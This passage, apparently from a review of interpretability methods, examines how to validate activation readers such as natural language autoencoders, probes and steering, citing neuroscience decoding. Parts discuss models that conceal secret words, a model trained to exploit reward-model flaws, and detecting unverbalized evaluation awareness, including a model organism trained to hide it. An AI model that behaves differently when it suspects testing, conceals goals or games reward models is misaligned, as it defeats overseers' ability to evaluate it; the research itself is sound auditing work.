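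The original oracle's high scores call for some caution because it did best, at 93%, when the activations came from a reply that gave a hint. An oracle that reconstructed a good hint could infer the word from it. But the original oracle's accuracy also remained high when the researchers had the models write controlled text that revealed little about the word. In any case, all the oracles had access to the hints, so the hints do not explain why an oracle would do worst on its own word.

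A missing report can be weak evidence that a secret word is absent. Suppose an oracle never names an absent secret word. If it names a present one 94% of the time, a missing report has a likelihood ratio of 0.06, which lowers the probability that the word is present from 50% to about 6%. With the 35% oracle, the ratio is 0.65 and the probability falls only to 39%. An auditor could estimate the detection rate by planting known secrets in copies of the target model and counting how many the oracle reports. But the rate for "moon" would have been a very misleading estimate of how often the "leaf" oracle finds "leaf", and an auditor looking for an unknown secret cannot plant that secret in advance.

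## Testing whether a written description is true of an activation

A verbalizer's guess at a secret word can be marked right or wrong, but a description of several sentences is harder to score because it may be only partly accurate and many different texts could be accurate. Researchers who decode text from brain recordings have the same problem, since a decoded sentence almost never matches the expected one word for word. They often test whether the decoded text fits the actual stimulus better than it fits other stimuli.

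### Identification tests

In an identification test, researchers compare the decoder's output with the correct stimulus and with several alternatives, and count a success if the correct one matches best. Kay and colleagues ran this kind of test when they matched recordings to 120 photographs.

A decoder's accuracy means little without the number of candidates it chose from. Suppose a decoder picks the correct photograph over one randomly chosen alternative 90% of the time. If the match scores are independent and normally distributed with equal spread, it will pick the correct photograph 61% of the time from ten candidates and 26% of the time from 100.

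The similarity of the candidates matters just as much. Suppose the 120 photographs had come from 12 categories, ten from each, and a decoder recovered only the category. It would pick the right photograph 10% of the time, which is 12 times the chance level. Against one random alternative, it would be right 96% of the time, because 110 of the other 119 photographs belong to different categories and it would guess correctly in half of the remaining comparisons. With one candidate from each category, it would always be right. Such a decoder could not have reached the 92% that Kay and colleagues reported for one person, but its pairwise score of 96% would look excellent without showing that it recovered only the category. Image decoders could similarly do well on the Natural Scenes Dataset by finding the right cluster of pictures.

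In *Mind captioning*, Horikawa (2025) tested whether written descriptions decoded from brain activity could identify the video a person was watching. Six people watched short videos in an fMRI scanner. A linear decoder used each recording to predict the vectors that a language model would compute for the video's caption. A search procedure then changed a candidate text word by word until the text's vectors were close to the predicted ones. The resulting descriptions identified the right video among 100 about half the time, compared with 1% for guessing.

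Researchers can also measure directly how similar a description is to a reference caption. Counting shared words is crude, since "a snake eats a bird" would get a perfect score if the correct caption were "a bird eats a snake". Measures based on a language model's vectors handle synonyms better, but they can give meaningless output a high score, as they did with "the the". Horikawa therefore subtracted each description's similarity to the captions of other videos from its similarity to the correct caption. An output that was the same for every video would average zero on this measure.

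Horikawa also shuffled the words of the descriptions. The shuffled versions still identified the videos fairly well, although the difference in similarity between correct and incorrect captions fell significantly. A list of the things in a video is therefore often enough to identify it. To test whether a decoder has recovered who did what to whom, researchers need incorrect captions that use the same words in different roles.

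An identification test is also easier than writing a description, because the right answer is always among the candidates. In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) measured the difference for a method that reads phrases such as "black hole" from activations. When they supplied the correct phrase as a candidate, it ranked in the top ten for 80% to 99% of prompts, depending on the language model. When the method had to propose the phrase itself, the correct phrase ranked in the top ten for 23% to 62%.

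### How natural language autoencoders work

A video has a caption, but an activation has no reference description to compare with a verbalizer's output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, avoid the need for one by checking whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the description. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of a verbalizer and a reconstructor, both of which start as copies of the target model. Each round of training has four steps:

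1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token of a fixed prompt and writes several descriptions of it, each a few short paragraphs long.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, reads a description and predicts the activation.
3. The verbalizer gets a higher reward the closer the prediction is to the real activation. Reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward, makes the better descriptions more likely in future.
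4. An ordinary regression step adjusts the reconstructor so that its predictions for these descriptions move closer to the real activations.

The reconstructor is in effect an encoding model that uses a written description as its features. Its accuracy is measured by the fraction of variance explained (FVE), which is the same R² used for encoding models, computed over whole activations. If always guessing the average activation gives a mean squared error of 0.50 and reconstructing from the descriptions gives 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15/0.50 = 0.70.

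Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both models on summaries from Claude Opus 4.5, which they had asked to imagine what a language model would be thinking about at the end of a passage. This gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4, and training on reconstruction then raised it to 0.6 to 0.8. A penalty during reconstruction training kept the verbalizer's writing close to the style of the summaries.

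The reward does not require a description to be true or even readable. The verbalizer could develop a private code with the reconstructor or copy the input text. Complete copying was impossible because the descriptions were shorter than many of the inputs, but the verbalizer did sometimes quote whole sentences.

### The developers' checks

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested whether the descriptions contained a private code by rewriting them. Paraphrasing the descriptions, translating them into French or reordering their points reduced the FVE only slightly. Translation would have destroyed a code that relied on particular English words. Condensing the descriptions to two or three sentences reduced the FVE much more, but it also removed real content.

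Claude Haiku 4.5 then picked out the descriptions' claims about the input text and checked them. Many were false, and the proportion stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than claims about names or quotations. For a text about Korean historical records, for example, one description referred to a particular chronicle that the text never mentioned.

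Next, they deleted individual claims and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text worsened it more than deleting unrelated false claims. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

Whether a claim recurred was a more practical guide to its truth. When the researchers separately described the activation at each of the last ten tokens of a text, claims that appeared in several descriptions were more likely to be true. But neighbouring activations share nearly all their context, so a false claim can recur too.

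All these checks concern the input, which the researcher already has. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also examined whether descriptions can reveal a model's suspicion that it is being tested when its reply doesn't mention it. Nobody can observe such a suspicion directly, so they changed the conditions in ways that should strengthen or weaken it. For each transcript, they described the activations for 50 random tokens of the model's replies and counted the transcript as "aware" if any description indicated a test.

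| Manipulation | Expected effect on measured awareness | Result for Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests compared with real use | Higher in tests | Above 5% on 10 of 16 tests, including 7 in which the model never voiced suspicion; 4% in internal coding sessions |
| Adding or subtracting a direction associated with being tested | Higher or lower | Moved as expected on all six tests |
| Rewriting test prompts to seem more realistic | Lower | Equal or lower on all 11 tests, with several differences within the noise |

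The percentages do not measure how strongly the model believes anything, and false positives can inflate them. If each description had a 0.1% chance of wrongly mentioning a test, 50 descriptions per transcript would flag about 5% of transcripts. The method can also miss awareness of being tested. On a test in which the model could blackmail an engineer, the method found less awareness than the model's own words showed, apparently because the 50 tokens often missed the relevant passage. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only for comparisons.

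Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that some internal state distinguishes tests from real use, but argue that the experiments do not show that this state is a belief about being tested. A state that represents artificial-sounding prompts or benchmark formatting would respond to the same manipulations. This objection is strongest for the comparison with real use and for the rewritten prompts. It is weaker for the added direction, which the researchers computed from a prompt saying that the model was being tested and a matched control prompt. But a direction associated with statements about testing could still lead the verbalizer to mention tests without changing what the target model believes.

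Šekrst and Geld base their objection on the difference between identifying an activation and characterising it. Suppose a description reads, "This state follows words like 'sorry' and 'unfortunately', and the model is deciding to soften bad news." The mention of those words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the right region of activation space. The claim about the decision could then be false without lowering the score. If that claim does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the prediction closer to the activation, whether or not it is true.

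### One false claim

Identification is easy for NLAs. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a publicly released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. For each conversation, the reconstructor predicted an activation from the NLA's description of the real activation, and from each of eight descriptions of activations from other conversations. The prediction from the correct description matched the real activation better in all 320 comparisons.

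A harder test used alternatives that differed from the original description in a single claim. A language model that had taken no part in the NLA's training made the edits, for example changing "trademark" to "copyright" in a description of a user's question about legal compliance. At least 96% of the words stayed the same. Some edits only substituted a synonym, such as "advantages" for "benefits". A language-model judge confirmed a change of meaning in 48% of the edits, and the main result uses only those.

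The original description won an average of 60.2% of comparisons against these alternatives, compared with 50% for guessing. The standard error over 35 conversations was 6.7 percentage points, and the 95% interval ran from 47.1% to 72.8%, so the result is not clearly above chance. Altering more claims did not clearly make the task easier, and the averages for one, two and four altered claims were all between 56.4% and 64.4%. Swapping words mechanically, without ensuring that a claim became false, gave results between 48% and 51%. The difference suggests that the reconstructor may be slightly sensitive to meaning.

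The test is hard because lightly paraphrasing a description can increase the angle between the predicted and real activations far more than adding a false claim does. Replacing the description with one from another conversation increased the angle by 23.86 degrees on average. Adding one false claim while keeping almost all the original wording increased it by 0.06 degrees, and lightly paraphrasing the description without changing its meaning increased it by 1.78 degrees.

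In another test, an outside model moderately reworded the descriptions. This typically moved the reconstructor's prediction only 2.1% of the way towards its prediction for another conversation's description. The result agrees with the earlier evidence against a private code. The reconstructor can work from ordinary English, but its prediction hardly changes when one detail of the description changes.

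Denamganaï regards the reconstructor as an unusually favourable judge, because it trained alongside the verbalizer and the test compares its predictions with the real activation, which a human reader never sees. But the comparison may not use all the information in those predictions. A small probe fitted to the reconstructor's output separated original descriptions from reworded versions that kept their meaning with an AUC of 0.903, compared with 0.533 for the angle alone. Both versions make the same claims, so this shows sensitivity to wording rather than to truth. Denamganaï has not yet applied the probe to the descriptions with one false claim.

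More seriously, the experiment assumes the original descriptions are true. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the claims of Anthropic's released NLA for the same language model against the input text and found 92.6% unsupported or contradicted. If that rate applied to the claims Denamganaï altered, most comparisons would have been between two false claims, and even a perfect judge of truth would choose the original only about 54% of the time. This figure is only illustrative, because the two studies used different texts and an unsupported claim is not always false. Still, Denamganaï's result is better evidence that reconstruction is insensitive to details than that the reconstructor cannot distinguish true claims from false ones.

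### Better reconstruction, less reliable claims

Lek and colleagues also retrained NLAs for three open models and evaluated them as training progressed. A language model split each description into claims and checked whether the input text supported, contradicted or failed to support each one. An index combining the share of unsupported or contradicted claims with the number of writing defects rose with the FVE, with correlations of 0.78, 0.96 and 0.90. Any two quantities that rise during training will correlate, so these figures do not show that better reconstruction causes more false claims, only that it does not protect against them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat, but they used other models and a different judge.

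At the same time, the descriptions became more informative. Lek and colleagues paired closely related texts that had different answers to the same question, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". They gave a judge either the right description or the description of the other text, and compared the probabilities it assigned to the correct answer. At the start of training, the probability was typically about two to three times as high with the right description. Within a few hundred updates, it was about three to eleven times as high. Descriptions can therefore gain specific information while also making more unsupported claims.

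Denamganaï describes another experiment in which an NLA reconstructed activations well from descriptions that were mostly implausible. Before training the NLA on Qwen2.5-7B, researchers replaced Claude's summaries with deliberately false ones. The NLA still reached an FVE of 0.68, compared with 0.70 for one prepared normally. A language-model judge rated only 0.7% of its claims as plausible, compared with 7.6% for the normal NLA, whose figure had been 21% before reconstruction training. The false summaries usually still quoted the last word of the text correctly, which may have provided much of the information needed for reconstruction. The study was small, with one older model and a fifth of the usual number of training documents, so larger NLAs may behave differently. In tests by Lek and colleagues, the released NLAs for models with 27 and 70 billion parameters made unsupported claims less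 often than the one for Qwen2.5-7B, but about 76% of their claims were still unsupported.

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the way NLAs score a reconstruction. Given a description, the best single prediction points towards the average of all the activations that fit it. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A description that means "east or west" rules out two of the four directions, but east and west average to zero, just as all four do. The best prediction is no better than it would be without the description, so the verbalizer gets no reward for providing useful information.

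Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the description and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description "east or west" rules out north, so it now earns a reward. The table compares this method with their retrained standard NLAs. Accuracy is how often a judge could identify properties of the text, such as topic or tense, from the description alone.

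| Target model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard NLA | Same, Flow-NLA | Accuracy, standard NLA | Accuracy, Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus 8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

The method reduced unsupported claims with little loss of accuracy, but most claims remained unsupported. The new reward still does not compare the claims with the text.

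In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained natural language autoencoders using a language-model judge that rewarded verifiably true claims and penalised verifiably false ones. When they used this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague and full of hedges, since a vague claim is hard to prove wrong. When they used it only for the final 50 rounds, verifiable claims became substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests.

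### Descriptions as hypotheses

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for recurring themes and using them to form hypotheses, which researchers then check with slower methods. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one such conversation, the descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, which suggested that the model had represented the user as a Russian speaker. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training examples, and they found some that paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in its original language. Those examples are evidence regardless of how many other claims in the descriptions were false.

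In another case, a rigged tool returned 492 as the answer to a sum, but the model gave the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed 491 before using the tool. A separate method, which traces how internal features influence an output, supported this explanation.

The researchers also compared automated auditors with and without an NLA. The auditors had to work out why a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 behaved oddly. Its developers had trained it to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's replies during training. Auditors with an NLA could find the cause without seeing any training data. When auditors could search the pretraining documents that described the flaws, search alone worked well and adding an NLA did not help.

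Šekrst and Geld reply that this defence works best for explanations of ordinary behaviour, where it is least needed because researchers can check them. They may have no independent test for a hidden goal or an unspoken belief in a model already in use. This is a strong objection to reporting an unchecked description as a finding, but a weaker one to using descriptions to decide where to look. The researchers who studied the language switching did not know its cause beforehand either, and they could still confirm it in the training data, although a model's suspicion that it is being tested may leave no such record.

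A method for generating hypotheses also needs a text-only baseline, here a language model that suggests explanations from the transcript. Researchers should compare the two by how many confirmed explanations each produces for the same amount of checking.

### Building a fair test

A fair test should not take its true claims from the description itself. A reader who has just read "trademark" in a description can easily choose "trademark" over "copyright", whether or not it is correct. The statements should come from the input text, as follows:

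1. Before generating any descriptions, researchers write one true statement about each text and three false ones of similar length and detail. If the true statement is "the user asks about trademark law", then "the user asks about copyright law" is a good alternative. "The user asks about baking" would be too easy, and "the user has a legal question" would also be true.
2. They check that the false statements really are false, and that a reader without a description picks the true one only about 25% of the time. A higher rate would mean that the wording gives the answer away.
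3. They fix the statements, the scoring rule and the number of texts.
4. They give a reader the description, but not the text or the activation, and the reader chooses a statement or answers "cannot tell".
5. They repeat step 4 with descriptions of closely related texts, to see how much of the score depends on the right activation.

The "cannot tell" option separates vague descriptions from misleading ones, which a single accuracy figure would mix together. The test also needs enough texts. Denamganaï's comparison used 35 conversations, but it would have needed about 120 to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a true rate of 60% from guessing.

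Passing this test would show only that the description contains correct information about the input, which a verbalizer could produce by text inversion. Claims about the model's processing need a separate score. Šekrst and Geld propose separating the two kinds of claim in the NLA's output too, and marking claims about processing as hypotheses until someone tests them.

Researchers can score claims about processing only when they know what happened inside the model or what caused its behaviour. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) used models trained to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of the trained models and had a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describe the difference. The descriptions revealed the word for most of the models.

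Bazzani and Mossing tested claims about causes. They gave Qwen3-8B a series of 30 multiple-choice questions with a square marking each correct answer, followed by one with the square next to a wrong answer. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the square and asked again. If the answer changed, the square had influenced the model. A judge had to infer from the NLA's description alone whether this had happened. Performance improved during the first 100 rounds of training but not during the next 400, and none of the changes to the method helped. This may be because the activations contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

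They also tested whether descriptions reveal properties of a text that the target model cannot readily report, such as the writer's native language. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read the descriptions than when it read the text. This result is better evidence than success on a test that the target model could pass by reading the text. But Claude Opus 4.8, given only the text, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B was in either case, so a stronger model could infer these properties without any activations.

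Denamganaï proposes ruling out such readers by changing the model's activations while keeping the transcript the same. For example, the experimenter might add a direction associated with a particular personality and then ask which of two descriptions fits the altered state. A reader with only the transcript would have to guess. The experimenter would also need to confirm, without using the verbalizer, that the change had produced the intended state, for instance by examining how the model continues the conversation.

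## Testing whether decoded information is used

A probe can accurately decode information that the model doesn't use. For example, it may correctly classify the subject of "the keys to the cabinet" as plural, while the model uses a different part of the activation to predict "are" rather than "is". To test whether the model uses the decoded information, researchers have to change that information and see whether the model's behaviour changes too.

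### The decoder's dictum

Neuroscientists often treat successful decoding as strong evidence about what a brain region represents. Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, call this assumption "the decoder's dictum" and argue that it is false. Like Kriegeskorte and Douglas, they count a state as a representation only if the system uses it, and decoding alone cannot show that it does.

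The earlier example of decoding from the retina shows why. Ritchie and colleagues quote the neuroscientist David Cox, who describes vision as a problem of format. Retinal cells carry all the information that later stages can use, but a later neuron cannot easily read an object's identity from them.

Many researchers hoped to avoid this problem by using only linear decoders. Ritchie and colleagues reply that a linear decoder will still use any difference between two conditions, whether or not the brain uses it. Kamitani and Tong, for instance, attributed their decoding of tilted patterns to small random biases in each voxel. Others have since proposed that the decoders rely on a broad map of preferred tilts across the visual cortex, or on responses to the patterns' edges, and researchers cannot tell from a decoding score which explanation is right.

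Higher decoding accuracy does not show that a brain region uses the decoded information. In one fMRI study, decoders identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and 65% from area MT, although MT is the region specialised for motion. Failure to decode information can be just as misleading. In another study, decoders could not distinguish individual faces from fMRI recordings of a region in monkeys, even though single neurons there strongly encode face identity.

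Linking decoding to behaviour helps test whether the brain uses the decoded information. In a 2007 study, people judged the shapes of objects while in a scanner. Two regions contained information about shape, but decoding succeeded on correct trials and failed on incorrect ones in only one of them, which suggests that only that region guided the answers. Ritchie and colleagues consider such links useful but not sufficient, because a region's information may correlate with behaviour without being in a form the brain can use. They prefer to test predictions from a psychological model, such as that people categorise an object faster when its activity pattern lies further from the decoder's boundary. This test is stricter, but an unused copy of the relevant signal would also pass it.

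### Lesions and stimulation

Neuroscientists can also intervene on brain activity. *What can we learn from inactivation studies?* distinguishes inactivation, which tests whether a region is necessary for a behaviour, from stimulation, which tests whether activity there is sufficient to change it.

Evidence from recordings can differ sharply from evidence from stimulation. Schrouff, Raccah and colleagues (2020), in *Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, recorded from 357 electrodes in the temporal cortex of eight people awaiting surgery for epilepsy. Forty-eight sites responded strongly and selectively to human faces, but electrical stimulation appeared to distort the perception of faces only when applied to one area, towards the back of the fusiform gyrus.

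These tools are coarse. Each electrode in that study covered about two millimetres of cortex, and the current's effects can spread much further. In one patient, *Bidirectional and Cross-Hemispheric Modulations of Face-Selective Neural Activity Induced by Electrical Stimulation* found that stimulating one face-selective region reduced face-selective activity in distant regions, including some in the other hemisphere. A change in perception may therefore depend on a region the researchers did not stimulate.

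Inactivating a brain region may not reveal its contribution, because other regions can compensate. In *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues (2022) silenced area LIP in one hemisphere of each of four monkeys. The monkeys had to judge the direction of moving dots or which of two targets had appeared first, and they answered by looking left or right. At first they chose the side opposite the silenced area less often. This bias mostly disappeared within about 500 trials, although the neurons remained silent, and in three of the monkeys it also weakened from one session to the next. Two earlier studies had silenced a smaller volume and found little or no effect. Jeurissen and colleagues conclude that finding no effect from inactivation does not rule out a causal role for the region.

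Artificial networks allow much more precise tests. *Latent circuit inference from heterogeneous neural responses during cognitive tasks* used a small recurrent network that judges either colour or motion, depending on context. A linear decoder found a strong motion signal even when the network was judging colour, but that signal did not drive its choices.

### Removing, adding and swapping

Researchers commonly use three interventions on language models. Suppose **h** is the activation for "cabinet" and **u** is a direction of length 1 that distinguishes plural from singular subjects. The dot product **h**·**u** measures how far the activation lies along that direction.

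- Removal subtracts that part of the activation: **h**′ = **h** − (**h**·**u**)**u**. If the model needs the direction, it should become worse at choosing between "is" and "are".
- Steering adds the direction with a chosen strength α: **h**′ = **h** + α**u**. After "the key to the cabinet", the model should become more likely to write "are".
- Swapping takes the value from another input with activation **g**: **h**′ = **h** + (**g**·**u** − **h**·**u**)**u**. If **g** comes from "the keys to the cabinet", the model should treat the single key as plural. Researchers can also swap the whole activation.

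In two dimensions, let **h** = (3, 4), **g** = (−2, 5) and **u** = (1, 0). Removal gives (0, 4), steering with α = 2 gives (5, 4), and swapping gives (−2, 4). The researcher then runs the remaining layers on each changed activation.

A probe's weights are not always a good choice for **u**. In the earlier noise-cancelling example, the best decoder gives a large weight to a voxel that contains only noise. Steering along those weights would change that voxel, even though the signal never affects it. Researchers therefore often steer with the difference between the average activations for two groups of texts.

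Two studies from 2021 showed that language models do not necessarily use the information that can be decoded from them. Ravichander and others trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which a property such as the verb's tense never varied and so could not help with the task. Probes could still decode that property, partly because the models' word embeddings already contained it.

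Elazar and others introduced amnesic probing, a removal test for BERT. Because removing one direction may leave the same information elsewhere in the activation, they fitted a probe, removed its direction, and repeated this until a linear probe could no longer find the property. They then measured how well BERT predicted words. Removing part-of-speech information harmed its predictions much more than removing the same number of random directions. Removing information about where phrases begin and end barely affected them, even though probes could decode that information well. Overall, a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the model relied on a property.

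### Directions that steer but do not predict

Recent work has focused on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Abdelnabi and Salem in which steering this recognition changed safety-related behaviour, though the size and direction of the effect varied between models. It also cites Hua and others, who trained a model to add type hints, a kind of annotation, to code during evaluations. Steering the model towards normal use reduced this behaviour.

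Donnelly and colleagues tested one of Hua and others' directions on a model they had trained to write a section sign (§) in its answers when it recognises an evaluation. They computed the direction from an ordinary copy of the model by contrasting prompts that describe an evaluation with prompts that describe normal use. Steering towards evaluation raised the rate of section signs on 13 of 14 datasets, and steering away lowered it on all 14. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the rate was 5.0% without steering, 40.8% with steering towards evaluation and 0.2% with steering away. Disrupting the model in general would be unlikely to produce opposite effects so consistently.

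However, the same direction was almost useless for predicting when the unsteered model would write the sign. Its AUC was between 0.44 and 0.50 on three of the four datasets used for this test. The fourth score, 0.931, is unreliable for a reason explained below.

A direction can influence behaviour but fail to predict it if activations also vary along the direction for unrelated reasons. Suppose awareness moves the activation by 1 unit along the direction, while differences in topic move it with a standard deviation of 5. The AUC for detecting awareness would then be only about 0.56, even if adding several units reliably changed the behaviour. A steering result therefore does not validate a direction as a detector, and the reverse is also true.

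### Editing a written description

Natural language autoencoders allow researchers to steer by editing text, because their reconstructor turns a description back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, which ends in "grab it". The description of the activation at the end of the line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers then changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description. They reconstructed an activation from each version and took the difference **Δ**, which they added to the original activation:

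**h**′ = **h** + α‖**h**‖ · **Δ**/‖**Δ**‖.

With α at 0.5 or more, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some outputs were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The researchers also tried replacing the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description. This had no effect on Opus 4.6 but consistently produced "mouse" in Claude Haiku 3.5, where they could use the layer at which earlier work had located the planning.

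The edited description in the rhyme test contains the word "mouse", so the added vector might simply make that word more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt offered a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 almost always answered with an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in five descriptions and averaged the resulting vectors. Steering with this average produced more odd numbers than steering with a random vector, and every answer was still a number.

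This is better evidence because the edit did not name the desired output. But the model's choice in this experiment depended on small details of the prompt, and the original preference for even numbers apparently could not be replicated through Anthropic's public interface. A random vector is a rather weak comparison when the choice is so easily changed. A vector from a paraphrase that keeps "reward" would be a stronger one, especially since Denamganaï found that rewording a description can move the reconstruction much more than changing a claim.

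### Controls for interventions

The random vector in the reward experiment, like the random directions in amnesic probing, was meant to show what any change of that size would do. For steering, the two vectors should have the same length. For removal, the two directions should account for similar shares of the activation's squared length. In an activation with 4,096 dimensions, a random direction accounts for 1/4,096 of the squared length on average. If the probe's direction accounts for 5%, removing it takes away about 200 times as much, so a larger effect would be unsurprising. A direction for an unrelated property that also accounts for about 5% would be a fairer comparison. Researchers should also try many control directions, because a single one might have an unusually large or small effect.

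An intervention can also damage other abilities. If removing the plural direction makes the model worse at choosing verbs, researchers need to check that its arithmetic has not declined just as much. Donnelly and colleagues chose steering strengths that did not lower performance. In the rhyme experiment, however, strong steering sometimes made the text incoherent.

Some damage occurs because the changed activation is unlike anything the later layers normally receive. If values along a direction always lie between 8 and 12, removing the direction sets the value to 0, which never normally occurs. Setting it to the average of 10 is safer. The rhyme edit with α = 0.5 added a vector half as long as the activation, which would turn the activation by about 27 degrees if the two were perpendicular. Swapping uses a value from a real input but can still create a combination that no real input would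 produce.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda described a subtler problem with swapping in 2023. Suppose the first of two activation values is 1 for plural subjects and −1 for singular ones, but later layers ignore it. The second value is 0 for all normal inputs, but would make the model write "are" if it were positive. A researcher searching for a direction that makes swaps succeed might find **u** = (1, 1)/√2. Swapping from a plural input (1, 0) into a singular input (−1, 0) gives

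(−1, 0) + √2 · (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

The swap makes the model output "are" by activating a pathway that normal inputs leave dormant, so the result wrongly suggests that the model uses the first value to choose the verb. Swapping each value separately exposes the error, because neither swap has any effect.

Wu and others replied in 2024 that this definition of an illusion would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations. They attributed the practical examples to how Makelov and others had trained and evaluated their directions. The two groups mainly disagree about how to interpret a direction whose parts have no effect when swapped separately. Reporting the results of those separate swaps is useful on either view.

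Backup pathways create the opposite problem by hiding the effect of a removal. McGrath and others reported in 2023 that when they disabled one attention layer in a language model, a later layer partly compensated, which they called the "hydra effect". This resembles the monkeys' recovery, which took hundreds of trials, but the model compensates within the same computation. Its weights stay the same, and the later layer responds differently because its input has changed.

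### When several explanations pass

Backup pathways also make it harder to decide which explanation is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this with a network small enough to check by hand. The input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, both copy X, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1, so the output always equals X.

Deleting either A or B alone changes nothing, because the other still copies the input. A researcher who deletes one unit at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. Another common test keeps only the units named in an explanation and sets the others to 0. The explanations "A does it", "B does it" and "both do it" all pass this test perfectly.

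Preferring the simplest explanation rules out "both do it" but does not settle whether A or B does it, because swapping them leaves the network unchanged. In the paper's terms, the test does not identify a unique explanation, and more data of the same kind would not help.

A different intervention, forcing one unit to 1 while the input is 0, does help. The table shows the results. If an explanation leaves out a unit, it implies that forcing that unit has no effect.

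| | Output without intervention | Output with A forced to 1, X = 0 | Output with B forced to 1, X = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual network | X | 1 | 1 |
| "A does it" | X | 1 | 0 |
| "B does it" | X | 0 | 1 |
| "Both do it" | X | 1 | 1 |

Only "both do it" now matches the results. When at least one candidate fits perfectly, adding interventions can reduce the number of candidates that remain but never increase it. The right interventions are obvious here because the network has only two units. In a model with 32 layers, a researcher could delete more than four billion combinations of layers, and the model's backup pathways may operate only in some contexts.

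The paper therefore recommends reporting all the explanations that pass instead of choosing one. After a successful steering experiment, researchers would report that the direction can change the behaviour, which is true even if other directions can too. To claim that the behaviour's mechanism is located there, they would need to rule out the alternatives. Even researchers who believe that every network implements one true algorithm need evidence that distinguishes it from other candidates.

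### Planting known content

Interventions test whether a model uses some information, but they do not show how often an activation reader misses information or reports something absent. For that, researchers need to know what the model contains, and they can arrange this by training it themselves:

1. They train a copy of a model to hold some content, such as a fact or a hidden goal.
2. They confirm from its behaviour that it has learned the content.
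3. They apply a reader that has never received the content to prompts that do not reveal it.
4. They apply the same reader to a copy without the content, to count false alarms.

A neuroscientist can teach someone a secret but cannot create an otherwise identical person who never learned it. PersonaQA and the secret-word models used planted facts of this kind, but each fact was the same in every conversation. Evaluation awareness is harder to plant because it varies from prompt to prompt.

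Researchers increasingly need a way to measure whether models recognise that they are being tested, because models are mentioning it less. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised evaluations 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested unprompted only 2.3% of the time, down from 11.0% for Opus 4.5.

In Donnelly and colleagues' model, the section sign serves as a label for each prompt. They trained Qwen3.5-27B on 164,470 synthetic documents about a fictional company whose "X100" models write the sign whenever they believe someone is evaluating them. At this stage, the model also discussed the rule at length in its reasoning. A second training stage, based on edited reasoning texts, taught it to keep writing the sign but stop mentioning evaluation. In the main tests, the researchers used the system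 prompt to tell the model that it was an X100.

The sign depends strongly on what the model is told. On HarmBench, its rate rose from 5.0% to 94.3% when the system prompt described an evaluation and fell to zero when the prompt stated that there was none. Across 14 datasets, the rate never exceeded 1% when the prompt denied an evaluation. The model also rarely voiced awareness of being evaluated under that prompt, though it still remarked on test questions in 11% to 20% of answers on three datasets of knowledge and reasoning questions.

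Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. They used ten linear probes, activation oracles and 22 versions of the Jacobian lens. The Jacobian lens converts an activation into scores for vocabulary words by approximating the later layers with an average linear map. They built them all on the original Qwen model, so none had learned what the sign meant. For each method, the table gives the AUC just before the model starts reasoning, using the version with the best median.

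| Dataset | Probe | Jacobian lens | Activation oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.702 |
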